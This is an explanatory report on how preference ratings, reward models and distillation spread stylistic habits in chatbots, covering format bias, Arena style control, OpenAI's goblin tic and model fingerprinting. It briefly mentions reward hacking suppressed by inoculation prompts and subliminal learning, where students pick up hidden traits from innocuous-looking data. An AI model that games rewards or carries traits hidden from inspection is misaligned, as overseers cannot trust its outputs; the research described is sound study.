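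The experiments with capitals also stop after supervised fine-tuning. Commercial chatbots usually go through preference training as well, which could strengthen or remove the tendency to write in capitals. Most of the detailed results come from models with 7 or 14 billion weights, and larger models might generalise differently.

According to *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic uses inoculation prompts in production, and they often greatly reduce reward hacking (gaming the measure of success used in training) without fully removing it. Commercial models may therefore have other suppressed habits, but this is not evidence that any of them has a suppressed habit of writing in capitals.

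## How human and automated ratings reward formatting

Preference training usually starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one picked by a person or another model. A style can spread at this stage even if answers that use it are picked over answers that don't only slightly more than half the time.

### From votes to a reward

Developers usually assume that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), which is a single number. The probability that answer A beats answer B is:

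P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so only the difference between the rewards matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62% and 2 gives 88%. The developer trains a reward model by adjusting its weights to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all pairs.

The votes don't include reasons. If bold text helps predict which answer won, a model trained to predict the votes can lower its loss by giving bold a bonus, even if bold merely tends to appear in answers that are better for other reasons.

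The developer then trains the chatbot to get high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the chatbot as it was after supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

J(p) = E_p[r(x, y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the chatbot's answers. The KL divergence is the average of log(p / p_ref) over the same answers, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The best possible solution is:

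p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of p* gives J(p) = β log Z(x) − β KL(p ‖ p*). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the KL divergence is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise, so p* maximizes J.

Suppose bold text earns an extra reward of 0.5 and β is 0.1. The odds of a bold answer then rise by a factor of e^5, or about 148. All else equal, a model that used bold 20% of the time would go from odds of 0.25 to about 37, which means using bold about 97% of the time, even though the raters in this example prefer bold in only 62% of comparisons. With β at 0.5, the same preference would raise the use of bold only to 40%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula shows how much a small preference can grow but can't be used to predict what a particular chatbot will do.

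### Pairs that differ only in format

Early research on style in ratings was mostly about length, because raters and reward models tend to favour longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended it to bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". The researchers had several open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. For each feature, they removed it from answers that had it, creating 200 pairs that were otherwise identical. A judge that ignored format would pick each version about half the time.

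GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, picked the bold version in 80% of pairs, called 19% ties and picked the plain version in 1%. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 89.5%. The results for some of the other judges, all of them open models, were:

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |
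| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |

(The paper's own breakdown of wins and ties for GPT-4 Turbo on lists works out at 71%, so one of the two figures is presumably a slip.)

Five judges favoured bold, but a sixth, Zephyr, picked it only 37.5% of the time. The five disagreed about emojis, so two copies of the same model could end up with opposite emoji habits if one were trained with Skywork-Critic and the other with FsfairX. Other researchers had trained FsfairX further to remove several known biases, producing OffsetBias. Formatting wasn't one of those biases, and OffsetBias picked lists more often than FsfairX did.

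Bold text could also change which of two different answers GPT-4 chose. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and chose the slightly more rigorous one. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 chose that answer instead.

The paper's evidence about human raters comes from about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, not from the matched pairs, which people didn't rate. The winning answers had bold, lists and exclamation marks more often than the losing ones, but they were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and may have been better in other ways. People showed no preference for emojis in these votes.

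### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues next tested how many biased votes it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every pair containing bold or lists from a preference dataset, then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won:

| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
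| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. So few pairs could have such a large effect because no other pairs counteracted them. If neither answer in a pair has bold, a bonus for bold doesn't change r_winner − r_loser, so the pair can't correct the bonus. In a dataset that already had many pairs favoring bold and many favoring its absence, 500 more would probably matter less.

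Zhang and colleagues call the 57.5% for bold a significant bias that filtering did not remove. But with 200 pairs, the standard error for a judge with no preference is about 3.5 points, so 57.5% is just outside the range that chance would usually produce.

Ordinary data had at least as strong an effect as the planted votes. A reward model trained without filtering out formatted answers scored the bold version higher in 89% of matched pairs and the list version higher in 92.5%. GPT-4 had supplied the scores in that dataset, so the reward model may have learned GPT-4's bias toward formatting.

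They also removed most of the bias by splitting the reward into one part for quality and one for formatting, and penalising any correlation between the quality part and the amount of bold or lists. The win rates fell to 50.5% and 53%, with little or no loss on a general test of reward models. Deleting pairs with formatting worked less well, because it threw away 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at judging answers.

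### What a chatbot learns from a biased reward

A chatbot can learn from a reward model in several ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has the chatbot write answers during training and adjusts its weights according to their scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers instead. It rearranges the formula for p* to express the reward through the chatbot's own probabilities, which turns the Bradley-Terry loss into:

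−log σ(β log [p(winner) / p_ref(winner)] − β log [p(loser) / p_ref(loser)])

Each probability is conditional on the prompt. Minimising this loss makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, compared with the reference model.

Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 that had been through supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold. They trained it with a reward model to which they had given both biases. For offline DPO, the model wrote all its answers once, before training. For iterative DPO, it wrote new answers in each of three rounds. They report how many answers contained each kind of formatting:

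| Model | Bold | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| before preference training | 0.37% | 26.96% |
| offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.74% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.85% | 57.44% |

Other teams trained the models in the last two rows from the same starting point, using reward models that Zhang and colleagues hadn't altered. Formatting increased in the trained models there too, so the effect doesn't depend on planted votes.

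Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold by about 99, compared with about 12 for offline DPO. One reason for the difference is that in iterative DPO the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score, including more with bold. Another is that Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, so the penalty no longer measured the distance from the original model, and the factor exp(r / β) could apply again in every round.

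A developer could easily have mistaken all this for progress, because over the same three rounds the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 10.2% to 33.06%. That score corrects for length but not for bold or lists.

Formatting can increase without any change to the model's weights. Some systems write several answers and show the one with the highest reward. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama 3's chat version and their doubly biased reward model, the share of answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as they increased the number of candidates.

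### What people vote for

Voters also favoured formatting in larger datasets. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a Gemini model compare the two answers in each of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from summer 2024 and record which showed more of each trait on a list. They measured how well each trait matched the votes, on a scale from −1 to 1. More structured formatting scored highest at 0.17, compared with 0.16 for length and 0.11 for factual correctness. If one answer had been more structured in every pair, 0.17 would mean that voters chose the more structured answer about 58.5% of the time.

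They also compared experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, using a dataset in which all three judged the same 10,000 pairs. The figure for structured formatting was 0.22 to 0.23 for experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore strengthen a preference that people already have.

Length doesn't fully explain why raters prefer formatted answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the differences between answers that best predicted votes in seven datasets, holding length constant and leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths. In the Chatbot Arena votes, Markdown formatting raised an answer's predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, or roughly 59.5% against 40.5%. This corresponds to a reward difference of 0.38. If the reward model learned exactly this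 difference, training to the optimum with β at 0.1 would take a chatbot from using Markdown in 20% of answers to about 92%.

Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that formatting caused the votes, but they point out that a model can learn a feature from the votes even if it didn't cause them. For example, if careful chatbots used more lists, a reward model could learn to reward lists even though voters had chosen those chatbots' answers only for their care.

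Raters also disagree about formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's predicted win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. No other feature they examined divided raters nearly as much.

People may not know how much formatting affects their own ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers. The survey didn't ask about length or formatting, but these and other omitted features were at least as closely associated with the ratings as the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities it did ask about. Those measures were crude, so the comparison doesn't prove that people valued factuality less than they said.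 But it suggests that raters who say they chose an answer because it was helpful may not mention that a list made it look helpful.

### When formatting outweighs correctness

Formatting is a more serious problem if it can make a wrong answer beat a right one. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies both the correctness and the style of answers. When the right answer had the better formatting, the models picked it 84% to 92% of the time. When the wrong answer had the better formatting, they picked the right one only 34% to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

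Sun and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which break the reward models' internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that were more active for Markdown than for the same words in plain text. One of these responds to the double asterisks that mark bold. Setting the ten most format-related features to zero raised the models' accuracy by 7.3 points on average when the wrong answer had the better formatting, and lowered it by 5.1 points when the right answer did. Accuracy changed by about 1 point when the formatting was the same.

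This is good evidence that formatting itself affects the scores, because the answers stayed the same. But the gap between the two cases only shrank from about 42 points to 30. The remaining 30 points could come from features left in place or from other differences between the answers, such as length.

Two other papers found similar problems outside reward models. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models acting as judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Having raters score accuracy separately from other qualities improved the models' evaluations, but didn't significantly improve those of crowd workers.

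### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, with one score for each model. A model could therefore climb the ranking by formatting its answers more heavily. In August 2024 the group behind the site, LMSYS (2024), added the differences in length and in the numbers of Markdown headers, bold elements and lists to the formula:

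P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · (style_A − style_B))

Here s is a model's score, and γ holds one weight for each feature of style. The scores and weights are estimated together from the votes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, which is a log-odds advantage of 0.41. If its heavier formatting accounts for 0.30 of that, removing the effect of style leaves an advantage of 0.11, and its expected win rate falls to about 53%.

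LMArena, as Chatbot Arena later called itself, reported that correcting for style changed its ranking. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues also corrected for emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The style-controlled ranking has since become the site's default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for length and Markdown.

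Arena acknowledges that the correction is limited because it relies on votes and not on an experiment. If better models also use more lists, the formula can't fully separate the effect of the lists from the effect of the better answers, and it might attribute some of one to the other.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 the experimental version of Meta's Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests.

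Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and compared its answers with the experimental version's. On their scale from −1 to 1, the experimental version scored 0.97 for being longer, 0.96 for using more bold and italics and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. A score of 0.96 means that the Gemini model judged the experimental version to have more bold and italics in at least 96% of the pairs.

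Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said on a podcast quoted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to reach the top of the site, and that the released version had no such tuning. His remarks make this one of the clearest public cases of a developer adjusting a chatbot to please voters and getting a much more decorated style. They don't show which training method Meta used, or how much of the high ranking came from formatting rather than length or enthusiasm.

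### Overused words

Ratings may also explain why chatbots overuse some words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that have become more common in scientific abstracts, probably because researchers write with chatbots. They found no evidence that the models' architecture or training text caused the overuse. Their comparisons of models were consistent with RLHF contributing to it, but an online study with human readers was less clear, because people may have reacted to "delve" differently from the other words.

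In a second paper that year, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, they looked for words that preference training might have made more common in Meta's Llama models. They then imitated the rating process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words. This is closer to a matched-pair test on people than the formatting studies above. But the participants weren't the workers who rated answers for Meta or OpenAI, so the experiment shows that ratings can produce this kind of overuse without establishing that they produced ChatGPT's "delve".

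### Changes in released chatbots

Developers sometimes announce changes in style. In its release notes for 29 January 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o now used emojis a bit more enthusiastically, perhaps especially when users used them too. Two months later, it said another update would bring fewer emojis and less elaborate Markdown, to make answers easier to read. OpenAI had evidently noticed the style and could make it more or less pronounced. It didn't explain in the notes how it made the changes, so they aren't evidence that ratings caused them.

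Freeburg mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. The company has also traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to flawed personality training.

In March 2026, Reddit users complained that ChatGPT had begun to end answers with clickbait-style offers. One offer, partly in capitals, was to reveal "the ONE THING DOCTORS ALMOST NEVER THINK TO CHECK". AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Is Now Using Clickbait Phrases Like "One Strange Trick" in Responses* (2026) attributes this to a change to the system prompt or to preference training, made to keep users in the conversation, but this is a guess by a minor website. OpenAI hadn't publicly addressed the reports by 7 March, so the cause wasn't known then.

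### Whether formatting wins because it helps

One objection is that raters like formatting because it is useful, so "format bias" is a misleading name for a reasonable preference. Numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow, and bold can help a reader find the answer. A textbook chapter on RLHF published by Manning defends style on similar grounds. It attributes Llama 3's high scores on Chatbot Arena to a more fun personality and argues that if RLHF makes models more fun, "that is delivered value".

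Matched pairs can't rule out that formatting improves answers. If two answers have the same words and a judge prefers the one with bold, the bold must have caused the preference, but it may have done so by making the answer better. The plain version may also be worse than ordinary prose, because Zhang and colleagues always produced it by removing the formatting from a formatted answer, and text written as a list can read badly without its list marks. A fairer test would also include pairs made by adding formatting to answers that a model wrote as prose.

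The objection applies less directly to automated judges. Bold text doesn't help a reward model skim, because the model processes it as asterisks among the other tokens. The model could have learned the preference from people who did benefit. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a few hundred votes were enough to create the same preference, and the design made the formatted version win whether or not it helped anyone. Helpfulness also can't justify scoring a wrong answer with neat headings above a right one without them.

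To find out whether the formatting helps people, researchers would need to give readers matched pairs and measure something other than preference, such as how quickly readers find a fact or how much they remember. None of the formatting studies described here did this.

Even if formatting helps most readers, preference training can produce too much of it. Suppose 82% of raters always choose lists and 18% always choose paragraphs, a simplified version of Movva and colleagues' estimate. The Bradley-Terry reward for lists is then ln(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.5. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a list by nearly four million. The chatbot would write lists for practically everyone, including the 18% who dislike them, unless the reward model could identify them from the prompt.

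## How a rewarded habit spreads to other settings and later models

A developer may apply a reward to only part of a chatbot's training, such as answers in one tone. The resulting habits can still appear elsewhere, because every answer comes from the same weights. This happened with OpenAI's models, which kept mentioning goblins between late 2025 and April 2026. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit to its source.

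### Tracing the goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggested that the new model was the cause, but a fashion among users could have produced a similar rise, and OpenAI didn't find the numbers alarming.

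A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at which ChatGPT personality the goblins came from. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot, which set its system prompt. One of these, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response, relative to all other traffic, was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

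OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly than this. The Nerdy prompt explains part of the difference. It told the model to be a "playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", although the published parts don't mention goblins. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. So the factor of 78 combines the effects of the prompt, the training and the users.

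OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it scored the outputs with those words higher.

That percentage doesn't show how large the bonus was, and OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them favouring the creature words. If the reward had no overall tendency to favour those words and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had picked out this reward for looking suspicious. With a few hundred datasets, chance couldn't plausibly explain the same percentage.

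The outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested whether the word itself raised the score by using matched pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues, for instance by changing "goblin" to "bug" and scoring the answer again. The habit could have grown either way, since training makes everything in a rewarded answer more likely, including words that merely came along with the playfulness. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum with a bonus of only 0.5 would raise a word's frequency from 0.01% of answers to about 1.5%.

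### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

A third of the goblin mentions came from outside the Nerdy personality, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit was spreading, the company tracked the rate of mentions with and without that prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

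Training could have produced this pattern by raising the raw score of "goblin" by the same amount in every context. Adding 1 to a token's raw score multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, however common the token was. A rare word's odds and probability are almost the same, so this increase would make mentions of "goblin" about 2.7 times as common, with or without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI doesn't report how the scores changed, so this is only a possible explanation.

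An inoculation prompt confines an unwanted trait by asking for it. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, not goblins, so the model still had to learn to mention goblins from the reward, and some of what it learned evidently applied under other prompts too.

The parallel rise doesn't prove that the Nerdy reward was responsible, because something else in the same training could have made goblins more common everywhere. A second training run without that reward would have settled the question, but OpenAI doesn't report one. Outsiders can't run one without the reward and the training data.

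### How reused answers strengthen a habit

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often in its rollouts (the answers it writes during training). Developers then use some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were justified.

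Reusing answers doesn't strengthen a habit by itself. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to match the frequencies in its examples, so a model trained on a random sample of its own answers, 1% of them with goblins, should go on mentioning goblins about 1% of the time. The habit grows if the selection favours it. If the developer is w times as likely to keep an answer with a goblin as one without, and the model learns the new frequencies exactly, then after n rounds:

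odds of a goblin = w^n × original odds

With w at 2, a rate of 1% would become about 2% after one round, 7.5% after three and 24% after five. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gives no figures for its own loop.

Reusing a model's answers as training data could also carry a habit from one setting to another. If a developer collected answers written under the Nerdy prompt and stored them without that prompt, fine-tuning on them would teach the model to write that way by default. OpenAI mentions reused outputs as one way a tic can spread, but it doesn't say how much of the spread they caused.

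### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered training examples that contained them. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, and OpenAI attributes the drop to the end of the Nerdy personality. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, used the words "goblin" and "gremlin" more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause.

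Retiring a personality removes its system prompt but doesn't change the model's weights. If all the Nerdy users had moved to other settings and seen goblins mentioned at the ordinary rate, total mentions would have fallen by only about 66%. GPT-5.5 had different weights, but its fine-tuning data already contained goblin mentions.

OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The instruction forbade talk of goblins, gremlins, trolls, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026). It did not remove the learned tendency. For users who wanted the creatures back, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

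Some outside evidence confirms that the tendency was still there. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, an online post about the discovery, quotes Arena, which had plotted how often GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" over time. Arena said it had no instruction against gremlins, so its visitors saw GPT-5.5 "run free". The plot supports OpenAI's account of the trend but not of its cause. The post also quotes another guess, that models trying too hard to write well fixate on one or two tricks. Both explanations could be true, since rewarding playful writing is one way to produce such a fixation.

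All of OpenAI's figures are relative, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. If one response in 10,000 did, the rate would have been about 1 in 375 for Nerdy and 1 in 29,000 for everything else. If one in 1,000 did, both rates would have been ten times as high. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, Wu, Li and colleagues recommend reporting the share of responses that contain a pattern and, separately, the share in which it is out of place. The second figure would be useful here because some people ask chatbots about goblins.

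### Recognising a model by its writing

People noticed the goblins because they stood out in answers about code. Most differences between models are harder to see in a single answer, but a program can find them. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chatbots from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

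They then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version:

| Version of the answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| original | 97.1% |
| no punctuation or other special characters | 95.1% |
| words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Markdown elements only, with "xxx" for the text | 73.1% |
| paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
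| one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Vocabulary is enough to identify which model wrote most answers, since the classifier did well even with the words in random order. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "based on" and "according to". Markdown alone was enough to identify the model in nearly three cases out of four, partly because Claude wrote many answers without any bold or headings. In a similar test with four base models, Markdown alone identified the right model only 38.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This fits Freeburg's finding that base models add little Markdown of their own.

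The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. But a paraphrase usually also keeps the order of the points, the examples and the approximate length, and a classifier could use any of these to identify the model. The researchers also trained a new classifier each time, so the results don't show that one trained on the original answers could identify the model from a paraphrase.

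A model can still be identified by its writing when it is told to avoid formatting. When four open chat models had to answer in plain text, accuracy in identifying which one wrote a response fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. An instruction can remove the most visible part of a style and leave most of the rest, so users may think they have changed a model's style more than they have.

Researchers had found such fingerprints before. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) reported that each model could be treated like an author with a distinct style, and *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith et al., 2025) found that models used different vocabulary even with the same instruction. Wu and colleagues, whose search ran to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models. They also note that Xiaomi replaced the version behind its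 MiMo-V2.6-Pro service on 25 September without changing the name, so answers collected before and after that date may have different fingerprints.

### Style passed from teacher to student

Developers often train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, can pass on the teacher's style along with its knowledge. Sun and colleagues first fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They then fine-tuned copies of one base model, Qwen, on answers from the chat versions of Llama and Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. In these experiments, style depended much more on which model wrote the fine-tuning examples than on which base model was used.

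Student models also pick up their teacher's sentence structure. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained each GPT-2 student on answers from one of five teachers, then tried to identify the teacher from the student's writing. Measuring how similar the student's texts were to each teacher's hardly helped. Sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition, worked better. A classifier that used the most common sequences found the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier based on short word sequences came close on some tasks and did slightly better on general instructions.

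A teacher model's style can survive later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at twelve public models descended from two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Other groups had trained these descendants further, ten of them without any new R1 answers. The researchers compared each model's grammatical patterns with those of ten possible teachers, then checked whether it was unusually close to one of them relative to how close the candidates were to each other. This method picked R1 for all twelve, on both maths and conversation prompts, and correctly didn't pick it for the two base models as they were before learning from R1.

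Jang and colleagues also followed thirteen public training histories and found that the teacher's patterns appeared during distillation and remained detectable at every later checkpoint, even after preference training and reinforcement learning. In another test, however, more supervised fine-tuning made an earlier teacher impossible to identify. The method also becomes much less accurate when the candidates include close relatives of the real teacher, so it is better at identifying a family of models than a particular version.

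How much style gets through depends on the training method as well. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, told a teacher to speak only Spanish and used it to train a small Qwen student on science questions. They varied who wrote the training answers and which of two losses the student had to minimise at each token:

forward KL = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

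reverse KL = Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

The student took up Spanish in most of the set-ups. It didn't when it wrote the training answers itself and minimised the reverse KL.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the next token can be one Spanish word or one English word, and the teacher gives the Spanish word a probability of 90% while the student gives it 0.1%. The forward KL pushes up the student's score for the Spanish word with a strength of 0.899. The reverse KL does so with a strength of only 0.009, because it weights each word by the student's probability. The student therefore keeps writing in English, and since the teacher can also write English, its probabilities are still useful for training the student to continue an English answer. When the teacher wrote the training answers, the student learned Spanish even with the reverse KL.

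Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers corresponds to using the forward KL on text the teacher wrote, which was one of the combinations that passed on the Spanish. This was a single experiment with small models, but it suggests that developers can distil a model's abilities without copying all of its style.

### What a word filter can miss

Filtering out examples that contain "goblin", as OpenAI did, removes the obvious way for the habit to pass from one model to the next, but there may be others. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase texts unrelated to that animal. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer the animal. Students also picked up the preference when the texts expressed dislike of the animal, so inspecting the content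 of the texts would not have revealed it.

This is a form of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiments, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025, the data were sequences of numbers. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. But it acknowledges that the effect appears reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose methods are not public.

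None of these experiments involved goblins, and a favourite animal is not the same as a favourite metaphor. But if metaphors can spread the same way, a model trained on its predecessor's playful answers might mention goblins too often even if the word never appeared in those answers.

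## System prompts, user settings and the conversation itself

OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt not to mention goblins, without changing the model's weights. Operators can also set a style for a whole service with one line in the prompt, such as "Answer in capitals."

### Why one line is enough

A chat model keeps nothing from one answer to the next. Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the system prompt and the conversation so far, including the new message. An instruction the operator wrote once is therefore part of the input for every token of every answer.

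A base model given the line "Answer in capitals." might continue with more rules, as if the line came from a style guide. Developers teach models to treat such lines as instructions by training them on conversations in which the answers comply with the instructions. After this training, the line can raise the probability of the first word being in capitals from almost 0 to nearly 1.

The effect has to be very strong to keep a whole answer in capitals, because the model picks the answer one token at a time. Suppose each word has a 99.9% chance of being in capitals if all the words before it were. A 300-word answer then has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of being entirely in capitals. At 99.99% per word, the chance is 97%.

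### Instructions that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. The test uses only instructions that a program can easily check, such as writing without lowercase letters, because human ratings are slow and expensive and a model acting as judge can make mistakes. It leaves out instructions such as using a funny tone, because people may disagree about whether an answer follows them.

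IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction. One kind requires an answer in English with "capital letters only", another requires lower case throughout, and a third sets how often words in full capitals should appear. Others set the exact number of bullet points or a minimum number of highlighted passages, or forbid commas.

Zhou and colleagues scored each answer in two ways. The strict score uses the answer as it stands. For the loose score, the program also tries removing the Markdown asterisks, the first line, the last line and every combination of these, and passes the answer if any version passes. So an answer that begins "Sure, here it is:" and continues in capitals fails the strict check but passes the loose one. Similarly, if a model is told to end an email with a particular postscript and puts it in bold, the asterisks make the answer fail only the strict check.

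On the strict measure, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions. Many prompts contained more than one instruction, and GPT-4 followed all of them in 76.89% of prompts. A small version of Google's PaLM 2 followed 55.76% of the instructions, and all of them in 43.07% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues show the results for letter case only in a chart.

Researchers soon used automatic checks for training as well as testing. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024) describes AutoIF, a method that trains models using code that checks their answers. The researchers searched their training data for word sequences from IFEval and found none, so the models probably hadn't memorised the test. But the models could still have practised the same kinds of instruction in different words.

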